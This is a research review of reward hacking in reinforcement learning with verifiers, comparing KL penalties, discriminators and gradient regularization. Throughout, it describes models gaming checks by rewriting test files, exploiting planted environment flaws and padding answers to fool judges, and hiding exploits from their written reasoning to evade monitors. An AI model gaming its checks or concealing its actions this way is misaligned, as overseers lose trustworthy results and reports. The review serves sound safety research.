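$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

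Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Suppose the exploit takes two decisions. The model first stops looking for a solution, which the reference policy does 50% of the time, and then rewrites the test, which the reference policy does in 20% of those cases. A policy that always does both has a divergence from the reference policy of $\ln 2 + \ln 5 = 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30$ nats. The reference policy completes the whole exploit 10% of the time, and $\ln 10$ is also 2.30, so summing over tokens gives the same divergence as treating the exploit as a single decision.

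The distinction does matter for the gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contrasts the gradient of the whole-response divergence, which counts each token's own divergence and that of all later tokens, with a token-level gradient, which counts only the token's own. In the example, the penalty on the decision to stop looking should be 2.30, because that decision leads to the rewritten test, but a token-level penalty is only 0.69. GRPO computes its penalty token by token, so Damani and colleagues have identified a real weakness.

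At these coefficients, though, correcting it would hardly help. Multiplied by β = 0.01, the two weights are 0.023 and 0.007. By comparison, Damani and colleagues ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight succeeds, this version pushes up every token of that response with a weight of 0.875.

Two comparisons of KL implementations support the same conclusion, although both used mathematics problems and measured accuracy rather than hacking. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two versions of the gradient at β = 0.001, and both gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The choice mattered much more when they trained a small model to imitate a large one, because the two models' output distributions were very different at the start. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found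 that the correct whole-response gradient produced better models than the alternatives, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Their coefficients included 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, all larger than any that Damani and colleagues tried.

Damani and colleagues are probably right that hacked responses have a low KL divergence, likely because the reference policy already writes such responses. A penalty computed on whole responses would also do little to discourage them.

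Hacking incurred only a small KL penalty, which explains why the penalty didn't stop it, but not why correct answers almost disappeared. The best policy under a KL penalty takes probability only from rejected responses, so at any β it solves at least as many puzzles as the reference policy. If the reference solves about 20%, the best policy's hack rate can't exceed 80%, but the hack rates in the actual runs were well above that.

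A plausible reason comes from the multiplication model, where an exploit shared by every prompt crowded out correct answers at high learning rates. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, whereas each expression solves a particular one. In a sample response that Damani and colleagues describe, the model skips the arithmetic and edits the test.

A much stronger penalty could still have an effect. On a puzzle that the model can't solve, a coefficient of about 0.45, 45 times the largest one tested, would be needed to keep an exploit that the reference policy uses 10% of the time below 50%. Even then, the best policy would exploit at least as often as the reference policy, which had learned from contaminated data.

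### A discriminator trained on the demonstrations

Damani and colleagues got much better results with a *discriminator*, a second model that estimates whether a response came from the demonstrations (here, o4-mini's solutions) or the policy. It starts as a copy of the language model with an extra output for this estimate, and it reads the two returned files but not the written reasoning. They trained it alongside the policy so it could learn to recognize the policy's new behaviors.

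The policy's reward is the product of two numbers,

$$R = V \cdot D,$$

where $V$ is 1 if the response passes the returned test and 0 if not, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. Damani and colleagues call the method VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning.

Multiplying the two parts of the reward makes both conditions necessary. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle honestly, and the discriminator gives an honest attempt 0.9 and an exploit 0.02. If the parts were added, an honest attempt would get 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 on average and an exploit 1 + 0.02 = 1.02, so the exploit would still get a slightly higher reward. With multiplication, the honest attempt gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average and the exploit 1 × 0.02 = 0.02. Damani and colleagues tried both methods on Countdown-Code, and adding the rewards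 worked considerably worse.

VARL had a hack rate of 1%. It used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the one of the three penalized runs with the same coefficient and no discriminator had a hack rate above 96%, so the penalty can't account for the difference. VARL's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as in a run trained directly on the original test. A run rewarded only by the discriminator hacked little but didn't get much better at the puzzles.

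The 1% and 60% figures may be slightly too favorable. Damani and colleagues say they ran the returned `solution.py` against the original `test.py`. If their program didn't also restore the original target, it would count a solution with a changed target as correct, and this model hacked by changing the target in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

VARL didn't prevent hacking from the start. The hack rate rose around step 30 and then fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once exploits became common, the discriminator learned to treat them as a sign of the policy. A perfect discriminator would behave in this way. If exploits make up 10% of the demonstrations, and it can tell only exploits from correct solutions, its scores depend on how common exploits are among the policy's accepted responses:

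| Exploits among accepted responses | Score for an exploit | Score for a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When 90% of accepted responses are exploits, the discriminator reduces an exploit's reward by 90%, while a KL penalty with β = 0.01 reduces it by about 2%. The discriminator also judges whole responses, which the penalty doesn't, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more. A run with a much larger β would help separate the two effects.

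The first row of the table gives no reason to expect a hack rate as low as 1%, because a perfect discriminator favors exploits once they are rarer than in the demonstrations. The real discriminator may have kept penalizing them because half of the policy responses it trained on were sampled from the whole run, including the burst of exploits around step 30. The policy's exploits may also have looked more alike than o4-mini's, which would make them easier to recognize. The run lasted only about 120 steps, and a longer one might have ended differently.

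The method also depends on most of the demonstrations being good. If most were exploits, the discriminator would reward exploiting. Damani and colleagues say that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking, and that they reduced but didn't eliminate the instability of training two models against each other.

### Bug fixes and stories

Two other tasks in the same paper concern drift in how a model writes, rather than exploits. In the first, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix bugs in competition programs, with unit tests as the verifier. With plain RLVR, the model learned to rewrite whole programs, although the prompt asked it not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as RLVR, with small edits like those of human programmers. A working rewrite isn't an exploit, but a KL penalty might discourage it. These runs had no penalty, so they can't show whether it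 would.

The team did vary the penalty in the second task, story writing. The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human stories from Reddit. Its reward came from a language model that compared each story with a human one. After plain RLVR, about 30% of the policy's stories were overwritten, and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

Across the same three coefficients, a stronger penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones in features such as tone and genre, but limited the gain in reward. Even at β = 0.01, the stories were less like human writing than VARL's. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, almost as high as plain RLVR's.

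This contrast fits the simpler explanation. Rewriting a test can take only one or two unusual decisions, while an overwritten style affects word choice throughout the response. At the earlier example's 0.05 nats per token, a 1,000-token story would incur a penalty of 0.5 at β = 0.01, over twenty times the penalty for the exploit. A property of the whole response can therefore incur a large KL penalty if it shows up in many tokens.

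The story results also make a programming error an unlikely explanation for the failure on Countdown-Code. Damani and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning code for every task, and β clearly mattered in story writing. Shah and colleagues show that one way of coding the penalty gives a gradient that averages to zero, but β would then have had no systematic effect on the stories either.

The penalty had another weakness in story writing, because it kept the model close to a reference model that imitated human authors poorly. Fine-tuning on human stories had made the reference model's stories *less* like human ones in the measured features, and its stories often lost coherence and repeated themselves.

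The discriminator learned from the human stories themselves, but when given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it short summaries of plot, character and style instead. Someone using a discriminator still has to decide which features of the demonstrations the policy should imitate.

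## Flawed coding environments: the UK AI Security Institute's training runs

The Countdown-Code comparison used one small model that had already seen the exploit in its fine-tuning data. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the KL penalty on larger models and described the exploits in the prompt instead. They reported these runs in March 2026 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They mainly wanted to reproduce an Anthropic study of whether models that learn to hack also become misaligned in other ways. They also found that the penalty did little to stop the hacking but seemed to affect whether the models' written reasoning disclosed it.

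### Three flaws and a request not to use them

The team took competition programming problems from the CodeContests dataset and built three flaws into the environment that ran the tests. Each flaw let a program pass the tests for any problem without solving it. In the prompt, the team described the flaws in plain English and asked the model not to use them.

Training used DAPO, with a KL penalty like GRPO's added back. A response earned 4 for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. The four models were:

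- Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers publish their training data and intermediate versions. The team started from versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.
- GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which OpenAI had already trained to reason.

The institute trained each model with KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. The largest is twice the highest coefficient used in the Countdown-Code runs and 20 times the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

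### Which runs learned to hack

All four models learned to hack at most of the coefficients. The exceptions don't follow the pattern that the case for the penalty would predict:

- **Olmo 7B** didn't learn to hack at β = 0, the setting where hacking should have been easiest. The team confirmed this to a reader who had seen a 100% hack rate after 300 steps in their own runs, and replied that different settings could explain the difference. Confusingly, an appendix compares Olmo 7B at 0 and 0.02 and describes the hack rates as similar, so it may show a different run.
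- **Olmo 32B** learned to hack in one run and then lost the behavior. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. The run that lost the behavior might have recovered it with more training.
- **GPT-OSS 120B** didn't hack consistently.

In a further set of runs with Olmo 32B, the team tried KL penalty coefficients up to 0.1 and several ways of describing the flaws. The model learned to hack faster at lower coefficients. This fits the reinforcement hypothesis, but it would also be expected if the penalty slowed all learning.

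In a separate experiment at Tencent, the KL penalty also delayed hacking. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 8,000 honest solutions and 3,000 exploits, then ran GRPO for 160 steps on software repositories with flawed tests. They defined the start of hacking as the step at which the hack rate, averaged over ten steps, reached 20%, provided it then stayed above 10%. Hacking started at step 72 without the penalty and at step 83 with β = 0.05. Over the last ten steps, the hack rate was 66% without the penalty and 67% with it.

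Delaying hacking didn't lead the model to solve more problems properly in that experiment. On new tasks, the penalized model properly solved 8.4% of problems in a single attempt and the unpenalized one 9.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who stopped both runs at step 75 would probably have concluded that the penalty prevented hacking.

### Why this is a hard test for the penalty

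In a June 2026 follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, Golechha, Black and Bloom explain that they selected problems the model solved less than 2% of the time, so honest attempts earned almost no reward. If the reference policy, given a description of the flaws, exploits one 10% of the time, most accepted responses are exploits at any β, as on the hard prompt computed earlier. At β = 0.02, the KL penalty for always exploiting would be only 0.05, compared with a reward of 4 for passing the tests.

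The team started with easier problems but switched to ones on which Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored only about 5%, because this made hacking more consistent. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single run, where early hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on the hardest problems as on the easiest. DAPO's dynamic sampling probably adds to this effect, because when the model can hardly ever solve a problem, most of the groups that the sampling keeps for that problem will contain an exploit.

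The hints also told the model how to cheat, so it didn't have to drift from its original behavior to discover an exploit. These runs therefore test only whether the penalty restrains the use of an exploit the model already knows. The team also varied a line at the end of the prompt, from encouraging hacking to forbidding it, in six runs with Olmo 7B at β = 0.02. The model learned to hack in every run, but soonest when the prompt encouraged it.

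Some of the March runs come closer to testing discovery, although all of them had a KL coefficient of 0. The team first fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the flaws, such as made-up news articles and blog posts, and then didn't mention the flaws in the prompt. Without a description in the prompt, the original models never hacked, and the fine-tuned ones hacked very rarely. Reinforcement learning then taught both Olmo models to hack, in two runs each, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to. When the team left the hints in the prompt by mistake, all four models learned to hack.

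Leaving out the penalty was not enough for the GPT-OSS models to find the exploits without hints, even though they had been fine-tuned on text about the exploits. The team also had to raise the upper clip limit and sample more responses per problem. This fits the suspicion that how a recipe keeps its outputs varied matters more for discovering exploits than the penalty does. But there was no penalized run for comparison, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have kept the Olmo models from learning the exploits.

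### Hacking without saying so

More surprisingly, the penalty also affected how often the models' written reasoning matched their output, although the prompt required the two to match. In the March runs, models trained at β = 0.02 often reasoned about a legitimate algorithm and then submitted an exploit. At β = 0, the reasoning more often described the exploit.

Golechha and colleagues call reasoning *unfaithful* when it doesn't match the output, whether the model hacks without mentioning it or plans a hack and doesn't carry it out. At this point they had compared only a couple of pairs of runs, and they declined to claim the penalty was the cause.

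The follow-up tested this by changing only the penalty. In three pairs of Olmo 32B runs with different random seeds, the penalized model was consistently less faithful. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the rate of unfaithful reasoning was already high without a penalty and rose to nearly 100% with one. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Qwen's high baseline may come from earlier fine-tuning on correct reasoning for this kind of problem.

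So the penalty isn't the only cause of unstated hacking. In the March runs that accidentally combined the synthetic documents with the hints, Olmo 32B also hacked without mentioning it, apparently with no penalty.

The studies' measurements of this are open to question. Many of the March plots rely on a keyword search, which would count a response that mentions an exploit only to reject it. For the important runs, the team had a language model read the reasoning, which should be more reliable, though the model can still misjudge vague or indirect statements. The GPT-OSS models were hard to score by any method because they learned to write two consecutive passages of reasoning and described the exploit in only one.

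### How a weak penalty can change the reasoning

At β = 0.02, the penalty made up roughly 2–3% of the total loss. It seems odd that a term too weak to stop the hacking could have such a large effect on the reasoning.

The follow-up's explanation is that the reward did very little to counter the KL penalty's effect on the reasoning. If a policy can write an exploit without thinking about it first, it earns the same reward whatever its reasoning contains, so even a small penalty can determine what kind of reasoning it produces. The penalty covers the reasoning tokens as well as the final program, and it favors text that resembles the reference policy's, which on a programming problem is usually an honest attempt at a solution.

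There is decent evidence that these exploits didn't depend on the reasoning. A reader of the March post took one of the released models, deleted its reasoning and let it continue. It still hacked in all 20 samples, although without the reasoning it failed badly at solving the actual problem. The follow-up found that the KL divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful than when it was faithful.

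If an exploit is hard enough that the model has to work it out in writing, Golechha and colleagues expect the reward to outweigh the penalty and keep the exploit visible in the reasoning. That would be somewhat reassuring about elaborate new exploits, but many real ones are simple. When the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several sets of tasks with known flaws, the models could almost always come up with the exploit without reasoning. The test measured whether they could do this, not how often they would choose to cheat.

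One part of the explanation needs more care, because planning an exploit makes it less surprising when it arrives. Suppose the reference policy plans an exploit in 1% of its reasoning and follows through half the time, while after ordinary reasoning it writes an exploit 0.5% of the time. The divergence of a policy that always exploits then divides up as follows:

| How the policy exploits | Reasoning (nats) | Program (nats) | Total (nats) |
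|---|---|---|---|
| States the plan first | 4.61 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| Reasons as if solving the problem | 0.01 | 5.30 | 5.31 |

The totals are practically the same. A penalty on whole responses would favor neither version, and about half of the best policy's exploits would be stated, as in the reference policy, for any value of β.

GRPO's token-by-token penalty discourages the plan for being unusual but gives it no credit for making the program less surprising later. It also discourages the surprising program, but the reward for passing the tests is far stronger. The expected result is ordinary reasoning combined with an exploit. If the institute's penalty worked this way, as its similarity to GRPO's suggests, the effect may come largely from how the penalty is computed. Repeating the runs with the whole-response gradient would be a good test of this.

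At first, the reward probably favors exploits that the model states in its reasoning. In the example, a plan leads to an exploit 100 times as often as ordinary reasoning does, so responses with a plan succeed far more often. This advantage fades as the policy learns to exploit with or without a plan, but the penalty on the plan remains. The follow-up allows for the possibility that a model first reasons about the exploit, and the penalty later removes the reasoning but not the exploit.

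A penalty aimed at suspicious responses can do something similar. Lu and colleagues had a language model read each response, including its reasoning, and removed the reward if it detected an exploit. The hack rate still ended at 68%, about the same as with no intervention. But the share of accepted responses whose program matched the reasoning fell from 97% to 32%, and the trained model began describing its exploits as routine engineering. Their penalty explicitly targeted visible cheating, whereas a KL penalty only penalizes reasoning for being unusual, so a developer might not think of it as training on the reasoning.

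### Penalizing only the output

If the trouble comes from penalizing the reasoning, one remedy is to apply the penalty only to the final program. In the follow-up, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved with this change.

That supports the proposed mechanism but leaves half of the effect unexplained. Part of the remainder may be unrelated to the penalty, since Qwen was often unfaithful without one. Part may also arise because the same network produces the reasoning and the program, so an update that makes the program more like the reference policy's may do the same to the reasoning.

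The team had more success when it kept the full KL penalty and deducted 0.5 from the reward whenever the language-model judge found the reasoning unfaithful. A successful hack still earned 4, so the model had a strong incentive to keep hacking, but its reasoning became faithful. A small deduction was enough, which again suggests that little else in training constrained the reasoning.

Golechha and colleagues are wary of recommending this. A policy trained against a judge may learn to satisfy the judge instead of reporting what it is doing, and the developer could then no longer rely on the judge as an independent check. Dropping the penalty altogether avoids that problem but may make the reasoning less readable.

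### Stated hacking and later misalignment

In the follow-up, models that were open about hacking had significantly higher misalignment scores than models that hacked without saying so. The scores average the rates of misaligned behavior over several tests unrelated to the training problems, such as whether the model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

The run with the deduction for unfaithful reasoning is evidence that the missing KL penalty did not cause the difference, even though the unpenalized policy was free to move further from its starting point in every respect. That run had the full penalty and faithful reasoning, and its misalignment score was also high.

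Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons its way to an exploit may absorb the bad behavior more deeply, while one that hacks without saying so has only memorized a trick. If so, the hacking that is easiest to catch would also do the most damage to the model's behavior elsewhere.

The evidence for this is still limited. In the March study, Olmo 7B scored 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02, even though its reasoning was much less faithful with the penalty. Olmo 32B's highest score in the main March comparison was 6.4%, at β = 0, and most of it came from one test, on which 27% of its responses were misaligned. With averages this low, a change on a single test can account for much of the difference between two models.

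Golechha and colleagues also raise a problem with the measurement. A model that has learned not to write down its real plans may do the same in the misalignment tests, which would give the judge less evidence. Some of the difference in scores could therefore be due to misalignment being harder to see rather than absent.

### Whether this happens in real training

The team calls the follow-up preliminary and is unsure how much it matters in practice. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, and the repeated-seed comparison used a single 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models might be more faithful to begin with, or their developers might train them to be.

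The environments were also unusually easy to exploit. The three flaws are plausible, since Anthropic had found the same ones in its own production training, but a real training run wouldn't normally combine them with a description in the prompt and problems that the model can hardly ever solve. Because there are only three exploits and they work everywhere, a model can memorize them instead of reasoning. A more varied set of flaws might force it to work each one out in writing, and by the team's explanation, the exploits should then show up in its reasoning.

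The biggest unknown is still whether the developers of closed models use a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues note that two families of open models, DeepSeek and Kimi, are trained with a KL penalty or something equivalent. Several companies say they avoid training on their models' reasoning so that it remains useful for catching bad behavior. Golechha and colleagues argue that companies that say this should also disclose any KL penalty on the reasoning, or any other term that rewards one kind of reasoning over another.

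## Gradient regularization and reference resets compared with the penalty

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its reference because developers expect the reward to be accurate there. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues ask whether training could instead favor regions where the reward is accurate, however far they are from the reference. Their method, *gradient regularization*, penalizes the policy in regions where the average reward changes steeply, without needing a reference policy. It usually outperformed a KL penalty in their experiments, but none of those used a test suite, and there are good reasons to doubt it would work as well on one.

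### What the method penalizes

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The length of its gradient measures how steeply the reward changes around that policy. Gradient regularization subtracts the squared length, with a weight set by $\gamma$:

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, but training is noisy and rarely sits there. If the reward falls off as $\frac{1}{2}a\,d^2$ at distance $d$ from the top, then at a distance of 0.01 the gradient has length 0.01 on a flat peak with $a=1$ and length 1 on a sharp peak with $a=100$. The gradient penalty squares this length, so it is ten thousand times larger on the sharp peak, and training tends to settle on flatter ones.

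Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives of the whole network. The team estimates it with a second ordinary gradient instead:

1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient $g_1$ of the loss, which is the negative of the objective.
2. Move the parameters a small distance along $g_1$, to $\theta+\varepsilon g_1$, where the loss is slightly worse.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ there, using the same responses.
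4. Go back to the original parameters and update them with $g_1+\gamma\,(g_2-g_1)/\varepsilon$.

Where the reward surface is nearly linear, the two gradients are almost equal and the correction is close to zero. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so $g_1$ cancels and the update is $g_2$. The method therefore closely resembles sharpness-aware minimization, an older technique for finding flat optima.

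Strictly, step 3 should use new responses from the shifted policy. Reusing the old ones introduces some bias but avoids the time needed to sample another batch. In one set of runs, sampling a batch took 7.4 seconds, and the second gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### Why flat optima might have accurate rewards

The theoretical argument is that gradient regularization leads to optima where small changes in the parameters barely lower the average reward. At such an optimum, small changes in a response also rarely change its reward much. If the true quality of a response changes only gradually, two nearly identical responses can't get very different rewards unless at least one of those rewards is wrong, so fewer such pairs should mean fewer errors.

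Suppose a judge scores a wrong answer 1 out of 5, but scores the same answer 5 out of 5 when it has extra brackets. The brackets don't make the answer any better, so the higher score is an error.

For the last step, Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of a reward model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. Call a pair of similar responses *sharp* if their rewards differ by more than $K$, although their true values differ by at most some smaller amount $m$. If a fraction $P$ of the policy's pairs are sharp, the model's prediction loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

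$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(m)\big)^2P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K=2$, $m=0.1$ and 10% sharp pairs, the excess is at least 0.025.

Under the bound, sharp pairs imply errors, but a reward without sharp pairs can still be wrong over a wide region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in that case their method might even cause reward hacking.

### Results with a reward model

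The first comparison with a KL penalty used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences in place of people. The team trained a reward model on them, ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models, and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the results with reference answers. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
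| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

This was a reasonably fair test because the team tuned the KL coefficient for each model size. It also ran the whole 1.5B pipeline two more times, and gradient regularization beat the penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model.

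### Format and judges in mathematics

The next experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and are closer to RLVR. A correct answer earned up to 2 points. Formatting earned up to 3 more, for giving an integer, using the right tags and following the template, so a well-formatted wrong answer could get 3 points out of 5. In one version a program checked the answer. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct judged it. The test accuracies were:

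| Reward and policy | Before | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the program computed the reward, the unregularized 0.5B policy concentrated on formatting at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularization gave slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues call this excessive focus on format a kind of reward hacking, but the reward explicitly included points for format. Giving format less weight might have had the same effect as gradient regularization.

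The policy hacked the judge in the usual sense. Although the judge was given the correct answer, the policy learned to get undeserved reward by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5B policy was far less accurate after training than before.

In that run, accuracy was 55.5% with the KL penalty and 1.9% without it. This is better evidence for the penalty than anything in the Countdown-Code comparison. The coefficient was 0.05, five times the largest one tested there. The exploit may also have been easier to penalize, because odd brackets and tags throughout a response probably add more KL divergence than a one-line change to a test file. For the 0.5B policy, though, the penalty's gain of 3.5 points was smaller than the standard deviation between unpenalized runs.

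The size of gradient regularization's lead is less certain here than on AlpacaFarm, because the team carried over the KL coefficient without tuning it for mathematics. The team also tried gradient regularization at two learning rates and got better results with the higher one, but used the lower one for the KL runs. A weaker penalty or a different learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

On MATH, training with a rule-based reward raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 46.3% to 54.8% with plain GRPO and to 57.6% with gradient regularization. The experiment did not include a run with a KL penalty. The researchers divided the questions into five groups by how well the model did on them before training. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy with plain GRPO rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With gradient regularization, accuracy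 on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

Ackermann and colleagues interpret the decline on harder questions as reward hacking too, but it could just as well be ordinary overfitting, since they don't identify any wrong answers that received a reward.

### Resets and the path of training

The same paper offers a new explanation of why reference resets help. *Scaling Up RL* introduced them because the KL term had come to dominate the loss. If that were the only reason resets help, a smaller KL coefficient should work equally well.

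The earlier result for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's resets, that $k$ stages at strength $\beta$ share the best policy of one stage at $\beta/k$, comes from applying the formula for the best policy once per stage. If training reaches that policy before each reset, then with reward $r$,

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad \pi_k\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/k)}.$$

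Five stages at 0.3, for example, should end where a single stage at 0.06 does.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model providing the true score, as Gao and colleagues did. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, with a coefficient of 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and compared it with a run at 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps, or six stages, the two runs had similar scores from the reward model used in training, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. (Six stages strictly correspond to a coefficient of 0.05 without resets, but the difference from 0.06 is small.)

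Two further comparisons make it unlikely that the team had picked a bad coefficient. No fixed coefficient they tried matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$, which has the same optimal policy as resetting the reference after every stage. This beat a constant coefficient but fell short of resets.

The path of training therefore matters, as well as the penalty coefficient and the final distance from the starting model. This qualifies Gao and colleagues' finding that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They varied the strength of the penalty but kept the reference fixed.

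It is less clear why the path matters. After each reset, the gradient grew at first and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that long stages implicitly regularize the gradient, so each new stage starts where the reward is more accurate. As this would predict, longer stages worked better. But resets also let the team use a much stronger penalty within each stage, so part of the benefit may come from moving in small, tightly restrained steps.

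The gains from resets also depended on the task and the model. On summarization, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but did not raise it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On AlpacaFarm, resets had no consistent advantage over a fixed reference.

These results are a partial exception to the prediction that reference resets weaken the restraint on reward hacking. They are poor evidence that resets helped DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because that model's KL coefficient was 300 times smaller than the 0.3 used here.

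### Flat exploits and fragile solutions

The flatness argument is much weaker for programs because it depends on true quality changing gradually between neighboring points in a continuous space of responses. Changing a single character in a correct Fibonacci function can make it fail, so two nearly identical programs can deserve rewards of 1 and 0, and a sharp change in reward doesn't indicate an error.

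However, exploits can be very flat. In Countdown-Code, a test that always returns `True` accepts any expression, with any variable names and any comments. Almost every small change to the rest of the response leaves the reward at 1, while one wrong digit makes an honest solution fail. Gradient regularization might therefore favor the exploit. An editable test file seems to produce a reward with flat but incorrect optima, though Ackermann and colleagues say they know of no such reward.

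Once training has converged, the size of the gradient also doesn't show whether a policy is honest. If a policy exploits the verifier on every prompt, every response gets a reward of 1, so the gradient and the penalty on it are both zero. An honest policy that solves 60% of its problems still has a gradient and is penalized for it. In the judge experiment, the gradient grew as hacking began, so it may be more useful for detecting a change than for measuring accuracy.

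In *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, GRPO without a KL penalty had consistently smaller gradients and higher training rewards than the penalized versions, but performed substantially worse in the final evaluation. The paper attributes this to the policy collapsing onto a narrow set of rewarded responses.

A more direct test comes from Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, who trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompt. They measured true reward on versions without the loophole, and used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in every run:

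| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (five) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse. The last method first trains the model briefly on clean examples, finds the main directions in which its weights move, and then restricts reinforcement learning to those directions. It may be less durable than the table suggests, because two passes come to about 190 steps at the stated batch size, and the version with five directions began hacking at about step 200. A stricter version with one direction stayed free of hacking for all 400 steps. Deng and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

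Their method uses examples known to be good, which the verifier can't provide. Damani and colleagues' discriminator did the same with its demonstrations. Gradient regularization uses only the policy and the reward, so, like the KL penalty, it is subject to Moya and colleagues' limit and can't guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct answers.

The only evidence for coding is indirect. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which gradient regularization lowered accuracy on CATCH, a set of coding problems with exploitable tests.

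Flatness may still help keep a policy's answers varied. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) combined sharpness-aware minimization with GRPO without a KL penalty. This raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a mathematics problem succeeded, without lowering the accuracy of single attempts. The paper's theory describes how the method can stop common accepted answers from crowding out rare ones. If the verifier is flawed, the method could preserve rare exploits on easy problems as well as rare honest solutions on hard ones.

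### Does conservative training make hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staying close to a reference in one stage of training increases reward hacking in the next. The experiment provides very little evidence about whether this holds for RLVR, where it would be a strong argument against the KL penalty.

The team first trained Qwen3-14B on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference. They used β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, then trained each resulting model on GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning against three learned reward models. Their measure of cumulative hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

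The design doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage, because the second stage also had a penalty on distance, and its coefficient also increased with β. There was no run without a penalty. The reward models were trained on general chat preferences, so the results are also weak evidence about verifiers.

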